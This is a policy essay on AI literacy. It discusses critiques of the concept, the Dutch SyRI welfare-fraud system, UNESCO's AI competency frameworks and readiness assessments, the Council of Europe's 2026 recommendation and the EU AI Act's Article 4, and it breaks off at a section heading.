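O'Byrne, an education researcher, made this argument in January 2026 about the phrase "AI illiteracy". He thinks it blames people for problems that come from poor design, opaque algorithms, and institutions that push staff to use new tools without support. A Tech Policy Press article gives a small example, the notice under ChatGPT that it can make mistakes and that users should check important information. The notice is true, but it moves the work of checking from the company to the user. According to the article, some users do have a duty to check, such as lawyers, whom courts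 have rightly punished for citing cases that AI had invented.

Others suspect the motives behind the policy. Watters, in *"AI Literacy" and the Pedagogy of the Oppressor*, notes that adding "literacy" to the name of a technology is a good way to sell it to schools, because literacy is already part of their mission. In *Against AI literacy* (2025), the educator Miriam Reynoldson rejects AI literacy outright as "a dangerous device of neoliberal education". Her objection rests partly on her dislike of generative AI and its developers, so it is unlikely to persuade anyone who does not share that dislike. A milder complaint is that much AI literacy teaching prepares students to adapt to AI. Times Higher Education's *Move beyond technical skills and embed AI literacy* recommends a different kind of AI literacy, which also teaches students that people can question, redesign or reject these systems.

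The best evidence for the objection is the comparison of 135 countries, in which Adams and colleagues found some AI literacy activity in 106, making it one of the strongest areas they measured. But only 18% required public bodies to disclose the algorithmic systems they use, and only 39 countries had frameworks to protect workers. They conclude that governments are preparing future generations for the AI economy without protecting them from its harms. They want the next phase of policy judged by enforceable protections, accountable institutions and clear ways to seek redress. In a foreword, Vilas Dhar, head of a foundation that funds AI work, admits that funders and advocates too often favour curricula and literacy campaigns because they are easier to measure and pay for, and "less contested".

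These figures show that governments find literacy easier than oversight, but not that literacy displaced oversight. A country with a literacy campaign and no oversight body might otherwise have had neither. Stronger evidence would be governments citing their literacy programmes as a reason to drop or delay rules for companies.

Supporters of AI literacy reply that rules and education need each other. According to *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, literacy "turns transparency into understanding". A law can force a company to publish how its system works, but few people benefit if hardly anyone can understand the information. Human oversight also requires education, because an official who must check a model's recommendations without training in how it fails may end up approving them all. Education in turn depends on rules, above all a duty to tell people when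 a decision was automated.

Ordinary people do not seem to see a conflict either. *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (2025) asked members of the public who should act against the harm that generative AI might do to news, and how. Participants named governments, publishers and technology companies, but they also frequently named schools, mainly to teach AI literacy. Regulation such as the EU's AI Act seldom gives schools this role.

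The objection is convincing when a state offers literacy instead of rules, but weak when it offers both, as the EU did by putting its literacy duty in the same law as its obligations on providers of high-risk systems. The Recommendation is less clear about whether blame can be shifted to the public. Under paragraph 42, responsibility and liability for decisions based on AI should always rest with "AI actors" according to their role, but paragraph 2 counts "end-users" as AI actors. A company could therefore cite the Recommendation to argue that a customer who relied on a false answer bears part of the responsibility, and the more AI education the customer has had, the better that argument would sound.

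### SyRI, a system that residents could neither see nor refuse

The Dutch government's Systeem Risico Indicatie (SyRI, "system for risk indication") is a test case for all four steps. It searched for people who might be committing welfare, tax or labour fraud. The Hague District Court (2020) stopped it in February 2020 and described how it worked, as far as the government would reveal this.

Municipalities, the tax authority, benefits agencies and other public bodies could jointly ask the minister of social affairs to run SyRI. The government then linked their files, with names replaced by codes, using up to 17 categories of data, such as work, taxes, housing, property and benefits. A risk model gave each person or business points for certain indicators, with more for less probable ones. Published examples included a couple registered at two addresses but living at one, and a bank balance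 that had grown very quickly within a year. A score above a fixed threshold counted as a potential hit. Analysts removed what they thought were false alarms, and the minister sent the remaining names to the public bodies as "risk reports", which could stay on a register for two years.

SyRI may not have been AI. The government called it "a simple decision tree" that compared existing records, while the claimants suspected it was self-learning software. The judges could not determine who was right because the government kept the risk model secret even from them, arguing that citizens who knew the indicators might change their behaviour. They accepted for the purposes of the case that SyRI did not use deep learning at the time, but found that the law allowed it.

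Presumably the officials who built and ran SyRI understood it, but few others did. Both houses of parliament passed the law behind it without a debate, although the data protection authority and the Council of State, the government's legal adviser, had criticised the plan. The law took effect in 2014. Leiden University's *Reijer Passchier’s AI research cited in Follow The Money article* (2021) reports the view of Passchier, a constitutional lawyer, that citizens, courts and parliament often do not understand how government systems work, so nobody can properly check the executive.

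The residents knew the least. The government had to announce each project in its official gazette, but no law required it to tell people that SyRI had processed their data or produced a report on them. People could ask to see the register, but few would do so without knowing it existed. The court found it hard to see how anyone could defend themselves against such a report.

The people whose records SyRI searched could not refuse it. It ran only in what the government called "problem districts", such as Bloemhof and Hillesluis in Rotterdam, and many of the people there could not give up their benefits to escape it. DutchNews.nl (2019) reported that Philip Alston, then the UN's expert on extreme poverty, said SyRI appeared to target poorer groups and criticised the secrecy around it and the lack of debate in parliament. In an online discussion (Ekker, *Hi, I’m Anton Ekker and I won the first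 case*), the claimants' lawyer recalled that the court had asked how the government chose the districts and, in his opinion, never got a clear answer.

Institutions did have the power to refuse. Parliament could have rejected the law. According to Privacy First, one of the organisations that sued, Rotterdam's mayor stopped the project in his city in 2019 over doubts about its legal basis, after residents protested. The other claimants included a national council of benefit recipients and two well-known writers who could explain the case on television. The country's largest trade union federation joined them.

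General AI education would at first have done very little for a resident of Bloemhof, because nobody had told her there was anything to question. Once the case was public, it could have helped her see why searching only poor districts is a problem. Investigators who look for fraud in one place will find more of it there, and the results then seem to confirm that the place was suspicious. Residents protested without a national AI course. They had lacked information about SyRI itself, and campaigners and journalists provided it.

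Education would probably have been most useful in parliament. A member who knew that any such system produces false alarms could have asked how many to expect, and whether anyone had tested the indicators. The answers might also have revealed how little the system achieved. An evaluation in the town of Capelle aan den IJssel later found that SyRI had produced no insights beyond those from other methods.

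SyRI therefore fits the democratic version of the argument far better than the individual one, and it creates a difficulty for step 2. The judges agreed that fighting fraud was a legitimate and pressing aim, but they struck down the legislation as a breach of the right to private life because it was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable" and lacked compensating safeguards. They did not need to understand the risk model to reject the law, since the government's failure to make it understandable was a large part of their reason. The state had a duty to explain a public system with this much power over people, and no level of public literacy would have fulfilled that duty.

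The government did not appeal. In April 2020 it announced that it wanted to learn from the case and build a new system, which Dutch voters and their representatives would also have to judge.

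## UNESCO's curriculum frameworks and country assessments

The 2021 Recommendation left ministries to work out for themselves what pupils should learn about AI. UNESCO has since supplied much of the detail in three voluntary tools: a competency framework for students, another for teachers, and a readiness assessment, which reviews how prepared a country is to apply the Recommendation.

### Twelve competencies for students

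A competency framework lists what learners or teachers should know and be able to do, usually by level. UNESCO launched its two AI frameworks at the Digital Learning Week conference in 2024. According to the New Zealand National Commission for UNESCO's *UNESCO AI competency Framework for Students and Teachers*, they should guide countries in helping students and teachers understand AI's potential and risks. Neither is a syllabus, so each ministry still has to choose the ages, subjects and hours.

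The student framework has four dimensions, each with three levels, which makes 12 competencies:

| Level | Human-centred mindset | Ethics of AI | AI techniques and applications | AI system design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understand | Human agency | Embodied ethics | AI foundations | Problem scoping |
| Apply | Human accountability | Safe and responsible use | Application skills | Architecture design |
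| Create | AI society citizenship | Ethics by design | Creating AI tools | Iteration and feedback loops |

"Human agency" means knowing that people direct AI and can control it, including through laws and institutions. In "embodied ethics", pupils work through dilemmas until they internalize the principles. "Problem scoping" includes asking whether a problem needs an AI system.

In *Human-centred AI competency development*, a 2026 presentation, Miao, the UNESCO official who led the work, assigns each level to a different group. "Understand" is AI literacy for citizens and the foundation for students. All students should have mastered "Apply" by the time they finish. "Create" is for optional courses.

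This division matters for the argument about accepting or refusing AI. Critical thinking about when people should *not* use AI belongs to the "Understand" level, which UNESCO wants everyone to learn. "AI society citizenship" belongs to the optional level, and its goals are mostly attitudes, such as seeing oneself as a critical citizen and accepting personal responsibilities. None of them involves taking part in a decision, such as whether a school should buy monitoring software. "Ethics by design" comes closer, because it prepares students to defend ethical design in regulation, but it is also optional. Lund and Teel found no substantive treatment of governance in UNESCO's framework. That is perhaps a little harsh, but most pupils who follow the framework could leave school without studying governance.

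At the technically demanding "Apply" level, UNESCO says every student should acquire age-appropriate AI programming skills and some knowledge of how to design an AI system. Long and Magerko did not require programming, but UNESCO's choice has some merit, since a pupil who has built a model and watched it fail will probably trust such models less blindly. However, a school with no working computers can't get its pupils to this level.

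### From paragraph 103 to a lesson about leaves

Understanding data is one of the Recommendation's demands that the student framework turns into classroom learning. Under paragraph 103, states should promote awareness programmes that cover data. At the framework's "Understand" level, pupils learn how developers use data and algorithms to train AI, and they estimate what data a planned system would need. At the "Apply" level, they learn to model and analyse data and to work with open datasets.

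A teacher could cover the first of these steps with Coglabs, a free app that lets students build their own machine-learning models, for instance to identify plants. UNESCO (2025) mentions it in a paper for a United Nations commission on science and technology. Suppose a class of 13-year-olds photographs 50 mango leaves and 50 guava leaves, all picked in the schoolyard on a sunny morning. The pupils label the pictures, train a model and find that it sorts fresh leaves from the same trees well. The teacher then hands out leaves that are dry, torn or in shadow, and the model makes mistakes. The pupils look through their photographs for the cause, add the kinds of leaf they had left out, train the model again and test it on leaves that were not used to train or test either version.

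The pupils have now learned that a model depends on its examples and that somebody chose them. This prepares them to discuss the firm that trained its hiring software on ten years of biased decisions. UNESCO's framework also allows "unplugged" teaching, without devices. For example, one group of pupils could use a set of leaf drawings to write sorting rules, then pass the rules to another group, whose drawings include leaves that break them.

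But the lesson omits much of what the Recommendation says about data. Photographs of leaves don't raise questions about privacy or about companies profiting from personal data. Miao's student goals do not include the "value of data" from paragraph 44, though pupils would probably learn about privacy under "safe and responsible use". Business models and the exploitation of users' data appear instead among the criteria officials should use to approve AI tools for schools. A good teacher could fill the gap by asking the class who should own the photographs if they showed pupils' faces.

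Paragraph 103 was also meant for the general public, but neither framework is written for adults who have left education, such as a 50-year-old whose bank uses a model to judge her loan application. UNESCO labelled the lowest level "AI literacy for citizens" but put it in a document for schools.

### Fifteen competencies for teachers

The Recommendation hardly mentions training teachers to teach about AI, a gap the teacher framework partly fills. RPTU's *UNESCO AI competence framework for teachers*, a summary from a German university, lists the framework's five dimensions as a human-centred mindset, the ethics of AI, AI foundations and applications, AI pedagogy, and AI for professional development. Each has three levels, with "acquire" intended for all teachers, "deepen" for experienced teachers and "create" for experts.

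At the first level, a teacher should know which human decisions shape an AI system and that relying on AI too much can weaken thinking. She should be able to test a tool herself and judge the quality of an AI-assisted lesson. At the second level, she learns her legal duties and why someone must be accountable for decisions about pupils. At the third, she helps to write or amend the ethical rules on AI.

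Six of the 15 competencies, those under AI pedagogy and professional development, are about using AI in a teacher's own work. None of the 15 titles mentions teaching pupils *about* AI, and the framework's stated direction is the "rights-based autonomous use of AI in education". A teacher could do well on it and plan excellent lessons with a chatbot, but struggle to explain to a 12-year-old where the chatbot's answers come from. The dimension on AI foundations would help her understand this herself, but explaining it to children is a separate skill. In a discussion of China, Miao notes that there is still a need to professionalise "AI teachers".

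Teachers seem to like the parts on ethics best. When UNESCO adapted the framework for universities, 1,178 university teachers from 68 countries evaluated the competencies. Their ratings ranged from 80% for using AI to transform their profession to 97% for ethical principles and for safe and responsible use. These ratings only show whether teachers approve of the competencies, and many teachers do not have time for the training needed to acquire them.

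In the presentation, Miao names three barriers: teachers are overloaded with more pressing priorities, they lack knowledge and support, and their schools' equipment is too old or doesn't work. Miao advises governments to weigh AI against those priorities before promoting it to teachers, and insists that teachers should not have to answer for conditions beyond their duties, such as whether the government has checked that the tools are safe.

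### How the readiness assessment works

The readiness assessment, which a government carries out with UNESCO's help, examines a whole country in five areas: law, society and culture, science and education, the economy, and technical infrastructure. It combines indicators with a national consultation, in which AI experts, data scientists and others explain their priorities and concerns. UNESCO then works with the government on policy recommendations and uses the gaps it has found to decide what support to offer.

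The assessment covers education and science together in one part. UNESCO's examples of what this part measures include spending on research and development, the output of research and innovation, and AI talent. These indicators can show whether a country can train and keep AI engineers, but they show little about public understanding. A country with three excellent universities could do well on all of them even if most of its adults did not know that software ranks job applications.

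UNESCO's advice on skills has a similar slant. It wants countries to invest in "AI-ready talent" and expand national education and retraining, and it cites Indonesia's need for 9 million more technology workers by 2030. Paragraph 101 of the Recommendation, however, asks states to empower the public. Retraining programmers does not do that, though a country may well need more technology workers.

The assessment has spread quickly. In its overview of its work in 2024, UNESCO (2025) counted 60 countries working with it to assess and improve their AI policies. By November 2025, the assessment was under way in more than 70. That figure includes countries that have not finished, so there are fewer completed reports than participating countries.

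Outside donors pay for much of this work. The Patrick McGovern Foundation has funded assessments in 15 countries over three rounds, Japan has funded them in 24, and the European Commission is supporting a project in 18. If these lists do not overlap, the three donors account for 57 countries, most of the total.

### Obstacles in Kenya, Senegal and South Africa

UNESCO's paper for the UN commission summarises findings from several of these assessments. In Kenya, 17% of the rural population has an internet connection, compared with 44% of the urban population, and most of the country's nine data centres are in Nairobi. An AI course that depends on an online chatbot would miss most rural children, though the version of the leaf lesson with drawings could still reach them. Worldwide, one in three people still have trouble getting online, according to UN DESA's *UNESCO’s Digital Learning Week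 2025*.

Senegal's assessment drew attention to language. AI farming tools trained only on data from urban, French-speaking regions failed in rural areas and in local languages, which may have harmed farmers. The language of AI education matters too, because a farmer who speaks Wolof or Pulaar particularly needs to know that such a tool may be wrong about her fields, and a course only in French may never reach her. Women made up fewer than 30% of Senegal's students in science and technology, so they also had less say in what researchers chose to study.

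South Africa is richer than either country, but its assessment found that only 15% of people had basic computer skills, compared with a global average of about 44%. UNESCO's student framework sets some AI programming as the standard for every student. Where so few people have basic computer skills, most schools are many years from meeting that standard, and a ministry might do better to concentrate on the "Understand" level.

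UNESCO does not discuss schoolteachers in this summary, perhaps because the commission had asked about science and innovation. According to its overview of 2024, the world will need 44 million more teachers by 2030, 15 million of them in sub-Saharan Africa, and 70% of ten-year-olds in low- and middle-income countries cannot understand a simple written text. Governments facing these problems will struggle to spare anyone for a course on AI.

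The summary has only indirect evidence on public awareness. UNESCO warns that tools which fail for women, rural people and speakers of minority languages reduce public trust in AI. In Senegal's case, some of that distrust would be well founded, and teaching people to trust the tools more would be the wrong response. Chile's assessment found a lack of information about how technology affects vulnerable groups, including children, which the government would need before it could inform parents.

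### How many countries have acted

In 2022, only seven countries had developed AI frameworks or programmes for teachers, according to a UNESCO figure that RPTU quotes. In 2026, Miao said that more than 50 countries were adopting the frameworks.

This is a large increase, but the two figures measure slightly different things. UNESCO's 2022 count covered countries that had already developed something, while the newer one includes countries still "developing or completing" a national framework. Egypt endorsed a framework for teachers in October 2025. Cambodia has started on its first, with support from UNESCO and money from the Global Partnership for Education, a fund for schooling in poorer countries. The Chinese frameworks Miao links to come from the province of Guangdong, so the count of countries includes provincial frameworks as well as national ones.

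More than 1,500 policymakers from around 130 countries have attended UNESCO's seminars on the frameworks, so awareness in ministries is probably high. It is much harder to find out how many teachers have had any training as a result. Adams and colleagues found some AI literacy activity in 106 countries, but this is an even looser count. People can therefore choose figures to support a claim of either rapid progress or hardly any.

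The older subject of media and information literacy gives some idea of what may happen next with AI literacy. For *Media and Information Literacy for All* (2025), UNESCO reviewed the subject's position in all 194 of its member states between February and June 2025. It found that 171 states acknowledged the importance of these competencies, or related ones, in national policy, sometimes only with a mention in a broader strategy. Only 17 states had a substantial policy devoted to the subject.

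In school curricula, the numbers were much lower:

| What UNESCO found in national curricula | Countries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Elements of media and information literacy as UNESCO defines it, including critical thinking | 84 | 43% |
| Digital skills only | 56 | 29% |
| Neither | 43 | 22% |
| Too little data to tell | 11 | 6% |

So UNESCO could not confirm that at least 87 of the governments that acknowledge these competencies in a policy have put them in the curriculum in anything like their full form. In Europe and North America, 91% of countries have elements of the subject in their curricula, compared with 9 of 54 in Africa. Another 19 African countries teach digital skills alone, as do 22 of the 46 countries in Asia and the Pacific.

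"Digital skills" here means technical skills, such as operating a computer or a program. A pupil in one of those 56 countries may learn to search the web but not to ask why one result comes first. AI literacy lessons could easily become just as narrow, because a lesson on writing prompts is easier to plan and test than one on whether a school should use AI to grade essays.

Even the 84 countries may be teaching less than their curricula suggest. UNESCO read documents and checked its findings with partner organisations, but it did not assess how much schools teach. In 75 of the 84, the subject is meant to be taught within several others, such as civics and language. UNESCO warns that it can be neglected this way because no single teacher is responsible for it, and recommends also teaching it as a separate course. Terms also differ between countries, so the researchers had to judge whether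 "digital literacy" or "civic education" in a given document included critical thinking.

### Disputes over UNESCO's role

UNESCO has drawn criticism for how it has used its position. Scapin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a site of global educational governance*, a short post about a journal article of the same title, describes tensions between human rights principles, member states' priorities, rapid digital change and the influence of large technology companies. Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on online learning, summarises what seems to be the same article, which finds a "structural decoupling" between UNESCO's rhetoric and the policies it carries out. On this view, UNESCO presents itself as a champion of rights and justice but also anticipates disruptive technologies and sometimes helps them along. Downes adds that UNESCO may see AI in education as an opportunity to strengthen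 its own role in governing.

UNESCO's tools provide some support for this. The Recommendation refers to human rights throughout, but the education indicators that UNESCO highlights in the readiness assessment are about research and talent. Paragraph 44 of the Recommendation includes taking part in decisions about AI, which is optional in the student framework. UNESCO's overview of 2024 also lists "UNESCO enlists major private companies to build stronger AI" among its 12 highlights.

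UNESCO has, however, published a survey showing that most of its members fall short on critical thinking, which an organisation that only wanted to please them would be unlikely to do. It also let a senior official declare that "administrative or commercial hype without AI competency is anti-educational", which would be unlikely if it were beholden to technology companies. One would also expect a gap between principles and practice in any body that can advise governments but not instruct them, even if it had no ambition to govern.

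*The ex-machination of teacher education* (2026) criticises a "colonial" politics that treats teachers as an outmoded profession and turns them into "techno-pedagogues and ethical gatekeepers". This extends to teachers the complaint about shifting responsibility to individuals. The objection has some force, because UNESCO wants experienced teachers to assess for themselves whether the makers of an AI tool designed it ethically, and few teachers have the time or access to do this properly. Miao answers that governments must regulate and validate the tools first. However, where a government adopts the list of competencies but skips the regulation, teachers still have to act as gatekeepers.

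UNESCO's stated position on AI in classrooms is cautious. According to GovTech, a UNESCO report found "little evidence to justify [AI tools'] wide use in classrooms" and called for strong data protection and continuous teacher training. At Digital Learning Week 2025, UNESCO and the ministers who attended agreed that AI in education must be human-centred, fair, safe and ethical. UNESCO's *AI and the future of education*, a collection of 21 essays, contains more disagreement. Its editors want a "global commons" for debating the subject, and point out that advanced models empower some people while a third of humanity is left out.

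In September 2026, UNESCO opened a global consultation on education in the age of AI. *Global consultation on education in the age of AI* (Downes, 2026) lists the themes of its background papers: education as a common good, digital and AI sovereignty, age-appropriate AI, learner safety, how schools buy AI, what it costs over its lifetime, and explainable AI. The critics raise several of these subjects too. A ministry that knows the full cost of a product and can demand an explanation of how it works can more easily turn a company down. The themes do not include teaching the public about AI, though people would need some of that teaching to answer the consultation's questions well. Responses were due by 15 October, and Downes, writing on 17 September, thought the deadline short.

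UNESCO may lack the money to act on the answers. Its head at the time, Audrey Azoulay, described its finances as strong after record voluntary contributions in 2024. By October 2025, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO Executive Board* (2025), the withdrawal of some member states had put the budget under severe strain. Many states, including the United Kingdom and the African group, wanted no increase, even for inflation. Saint Lucia urged the next head to raise more voluntary money without conditions, because donors who choose which projects to fund can leave others short. A foundation or government that pays for a country assessment gets a published report fairly soon, but training the teachers the country is found to lack takes years and has no obvious sponsor.

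## European instruments: the Council of Europe's recommendation and the EU AI Act

UNESCO can only advise governments on AI literacy, but two European organisations, the Council of Europe and the EU, can adopt or negotiate binding rules. The Council of Europe has a treaty with an article on digital literacy and, since September 2026, a recommendation on AI literacy. Both cover the whole population, but so far neither is binding. The EU has Article 4 of its AI Act, which is binding but covers only people who work with AI, and which the EU weakened in July 2026.

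### Article 20 of the Framework Convention

Article 20 of the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, quoted in *Discussion paper on Draft Recommendation on AI literacy* (Holmes, 2025), requires each party to encourage and promote an "adequate" level of digital literacy and skills across its whole population. This includes expert skills for the people who identify, assess and reduce the risks of AI systems, such as inspectors and auditors. The article therefore combines public education and competent oversight in one duty, whereas critics of AI literacy policy complain that governments offer education instead of oversight.

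The duty is still light. "Must" is stronger than UNESCO's "should", but a government can encourage and promote something while spending very little. The article does not define "adequate" or mention AI literacy, so a country that taught pensioners to use email could argue that it was complying. In the preamble, the parties also recognise a need to promote both knowledge about AI systems and "trust in" them. These aims can conflict, because someone who learns how often a benefits system makes mistakes may sensibly trust it less.

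The European Parliament consented to the convention by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The EU ratified it in May 2026, and Albania signed in June, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. In October the convention was still well short of the ratifications it needs, so Article 20 was not in force. The EU's ratification also has little effect on schools, because member states decide what their pupils learn.

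### The recommendation of September 2026

The Council of Europe has meanwhile taken the quicker route of a recommendation. Its Committee of Ministers, on which all 46 member governments sit, adopted Recommendation CM/Rec(2026)12 on AI literacy at a meeting in Monaco. In its announcement of 4 September 2026, the Council of Europe says the recommendation gives "concrete effect" to Article 20. The recommendation is addressed to all 46 governments, including those that have not signed the convention, but like UNESCO's Recommendation it is not legally binding.

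The Council of Europe's short leaflet *Artificial Intelligence Literacy for Democratic Societies* (2026) summarises the recommendation. It cites the draft as its source, so the adopted wording may differ in places, though the announcement confirms the main structure.

The recommendation divides AI literacy into three dimensions. The *human* dimension covers what AI does to people and societies, including their rights, thinking and environment. The *technological* dimension covers how AI systems work, such as their dependence on data and the role of probability in their output. The *practical* dimension covers using AI safely and effectively in real situations. Under the recommendation, schools should teach the three together but pay particular attention to the human one.

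Suppose a school wants to buy cameras that take attendance by recognising faces. In the technological part of a lesson, pupils would learn that the software compares each face with stored photographs and accepts a match above a certain score. In the practical part, they might test a demo and see whether it still recognises them in glasses or poor light. In the human part, they would discuss whether the school should keep a record of children's faces, what happens to a girl whom the camera wrongly marks absent, and who decides. They would discuss these questions badly without the first two parts, which is a good reason not to teach any dimension alone.

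The discussion paper, by the consultant Holmes, gives three reasons for putting the human dimension at the centre: it reflects the Council of Europe's core values of human rights, democracy and the rule of law; other courses neglect it; and technical knowledge and practical skills quickly go out of date.

The last of these is the most persuasive for a ministry that revises its curriculum once a decade. Prompt-writing tips from 2023 are of little use today, while the question of who should be allowed to store children's facial data has hardly changed. But some technical knowledge also lasts, such as the fact that a model learns from examples that somebody chose. And parts of the human dimension date quickly, such as lessons about AI and jobs, which depend on what AI can do that year.

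The second reason is overstated. The Council of Europe says the recommendation's emphasis sets it apart from other frameworks, which it says focus mainly on technical skills. But two of the four dimensions in UNESCO's student framework are a human-centred mindset and ethics.

The difference from UNESCO is clearer on programming. UNESCO wants every student to acquire some AI programming skills. Holmes argued that most people don't need to write algorithms, but that everyone needs to be aware of how people create them, what data they rely on and what biases they may introduce. Writing a simple algorithm can help build this awareness, but it isn't the goal. This approach is more realistic for adults and for schools without computers. However, Holmes associates measurable skills with "competences" and not with awareness, so if awareness is the main goal, governments will find it hard to tell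 whether they have achieved it.

### Twenty-two principles, seven recommendations

The 22 guiding principles fall under four themes:

| Theme | Principles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational understanding of AI | 6 | Data shape what AI systems produce; AI includes prediction and recommendation systems as well as chatbots |
| Human rights, ethics and dignity | 5 | Children and disadvantaged groups need special protection |
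| Democracy, the rule of law and the public sphere | 5 | Public authorities must be able to explain decisions made with AI; people must be able to contest them |
| Social agency, critical thinking and responsibility | 6 | People should not hand over their judgement to AI; communities should take part in decisions about it |

Only six of the 22 are mainly about what AI is. Several of the others are demands on governments, since a pupil who learns that she should be able to contest a decision still needs a law to give her the right to do so.

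The last principle in the table covers taking part in decisions about AI, the use of AI literacy that official frameworks tend to neglect. The Council of Europe wants individuals and communities to "participate meaningfully" in decisions on how AI is developed, used and governed, and lists this ability among the results it intends for everyone.

*Guidelines for developing and promoting the human dimension for AI literacy*, by Holmes, Persson and colleagues, sets out an earlier list of 18 principles drawn up by the Council of Europe's consultants. This list is more political in places than the one in the leaflet. It has separate principles on the weaponisation of AI, rivalry between great powers, and policing, none of which has its own principle in the leaflet. The Council's statute excludes national defence from its work, which may explain why the leaflet has no separate principle on weaponisation.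 The consultants also included a principle on "choosing when not to use AI". The leaflet's nearest equivalent, on making informed choices about using AI, is milder.

Refusal appears again in the intended results, which include people being able to "use or refuse AI with informed judgement". No other statement in these international texts says as clearly that education should prepare people to decline AI, and it rests on the argument from informed choice. But none of the 22 principles, as the leaflet summarises them, asks schools or public offices to keep an alternative for those who refuse. A parent who understands the attendance cameras and objects to them still needs the school to have a teacher who can take the register. In the discussion paper, Holmes had gone further and questioned whether using AI in education was acceptable at all, partly because it takes money from teacher training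 and school buildings.

The seven recommendations to governments are more ordinary. They should:

1. adopt the three-dimensional model;
2. review their laws, strategies and curricula against it;
3. involve the people and organisations concerned, and give them the resources and training to take part;
4. promote AI literacy in schools, in adult learning and through public awareness work;
5. provide professional training;
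6. translate the text and distribute it;
7. review what they have done within five years, or sooner where appropriate.

The fifth goes further than UNESCO's Recommendation on training teachers, because it also includes public officials, though it gives particular attention to teachers. Officials who commission a system like the Dutch government's SyRI may need the training more than the residents whose files it searches. The third is also an improvement, because a council of benefit recipients can't contribute much to an AI curriculum if nobody pays for its time.

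Like UNESCO, the leaflet sets no target, budget or common measure, so a review in 2031 could consist of 46 governments describing their own activities in their own terms.

### Can schools teach that AI is unable to reason?

The leaflet's summary of "AI has limits", one of the six principles on what AI is, describes AI as error-prone and "unable to truly think, understand or reason like humans". Another principle describes AI as a tool that can seem human but "lacks real understanding or agency". If ministries copy these sentences into textbooks, teachers will present them as facts for years.

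The sentence on reasoning was already open to doubt when the ministers adopted it. Their education committee had approved the draft in March 2026. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (The Decoder, May 2026) reported that an internal OpenAI model had disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. In November, an AI research system proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem on the limits of quantum computers. Scott Aaronson, one of the two researchers it is named after, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that the proof-checking program Lean has certified the proof and that human experts have gone through it and understood it. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), an analysis on the forum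 LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results.

The principle runs together several claims, which the proofs affect very differently.

If "unable to reason" is a claim about *what AI systems can do*, it is now false, or at least badly misleading. A mathematical proof is a chain of reasoning in which each step either follows from the earlier ones or does not. A system that finds a correct proof where experts had failed for decades can do what people normally call reasoning.

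The words "like humans" make it a claim about *how* AI systems reach their results, which is much easier to defend. Models learn from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and they go wrong in unfamiliar ways. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) gave 18 models questions that people find easy. The best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged only 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question, so "error-prone" remains true. A person who can prove a new theorem does not usually fail at questions like these.

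The claim about *understanding* raises a different issue. In 1980, the philosopher John Searle imagined a man in a closed room who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook for manipulating symbols. His answers are perfect, but he doesn't understand a word. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Many philosophers disagree, some because they think the whole system of man and rulebook might understand Chinese even if the man does not. A new proof can't settle this dispute, because Searle already allowed for perfect answers. For the same reason, his view implies nothing about which problems AI will fail to solve. But a pupil who hears that AI "lacks real understanding" will probably wrongly take this to mean that there are problems it can't solve.

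Holmes makes a related simplification in the discussion paper, complaining that courses seldom explain that text generators only predict the likely next word and cannot know whether it is correct. These systems do produce text piece by piece, but "only" leaves out the later training that rewards better answers and the tools that let a system search the web or check its work with a proof checker. This is the kind of technical knowledge that Holmes warned would go out of date.

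The drafters had a sensible purpose. Holmes and colleagues worried that systems which imitate human conversation lead people to think the systems have human-like intentions, and some people do treat a chatbot as a friend who cares about them. But a teacher can warn against this without denying that AI can reason, and an exaggerated claim may even weaken the warning. If a chatbot has just solved a 15-year-old's hardest mathematics problem and explained every step, she has reason to doubt a teacher who tells her that it cannot reason. She may then also doubt what the teacher says about privacy. If she believes the teacher, she may reject correct answers or assume that no AI system could ever do the job she is training for.

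The consultants' own list included a better-worded principle, that "machine learning is different from human learning". This remains true however capable the models become, and pupils can go on to find out what the differences are. A textbook could add that AI systems solve some problems that experts cannot and fail at others that people find easy, that a fluent answer can be wrong, and that philosophers disagree about whether these systems understand anything.

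Another of the 22 principles gives ministries a reason to make this change. It requires claims about AI's effectiveness and safety to rest on independent scientific evidence that is open to scrutiny. Claims about AI's limits should meet the same standard. Waiting for the five-year review would be a mistake, because the sentence on reasoning no longer held by the time the ministers voted, six months after the committee approved it.

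### Whom the AI Act has in mind, and whom it helps

Article 3(56) of the AI Act defines AI literacy as the skills and knowledge that allow providers, deployers and "affected persons" to make "an informed deployment of AI ..." (quoted in Cabral, 2025). The definition also includes awareness of AI's opportunities and risks and of "possible harm it can cause", taking into account each group's rights and obligations under the Act.

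"Affected persons" are the people on whom others use AI, such as a woman whose bank uses a model to assess her loan application. The first half of the definition fits her poorly because she does not deploy anything, though the second half fits her well. But Article 4, the only article that turns the definition into a general duty to train anyone, covers only the staff of providers and deployers, and others who operate or use AI systems on their behalf. The bank therefore has to train its loan officer, and a contractor who runs the system for it, but not the applicant.

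Article 4 covers the loan applicant only indirectly, by requiring the bank to consider the people on whom it will use the system when it chooses its staff training. This could help her a good deal if the loan officer learns, for example, that the model tends to underrate people with irregular incomes, but she still depends on the officer to notice. Other parts of the Act give her ways to act for herself, such as the right to an explanation of certain individual decisions, but she can use that right only if she knows about it.

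Lawyers have also disagreed about which AI systems Article 4 covers. Cabral argued that it applies only to systems in one of the Act's risk categories, because the Act's definition of AI literacy refers to rights and obligations under the Act, and other systems carry none. On this reading, a shop that used AI to sort its stock photographs would not have to train anyone. In its guidance of May 2025, the Commission took the broader view that the duty applies to all providers and deployers, as summarised in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Publishes Q&A on AI Literacy* (2025). The lawmakers seem to agree, since they describe the original duty the same way in the introduction to the 2026 amending law.

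Article 26(2) sets a stronger rule for people who oversee high-risk systems. Deployers must assign oversight to someone with the necessary competence, training and authority. Cabral explains that this person needs deeper knowledge of the particular system than Article 4 requires of staff in general.

### From "a sufficient level" to "support the development"

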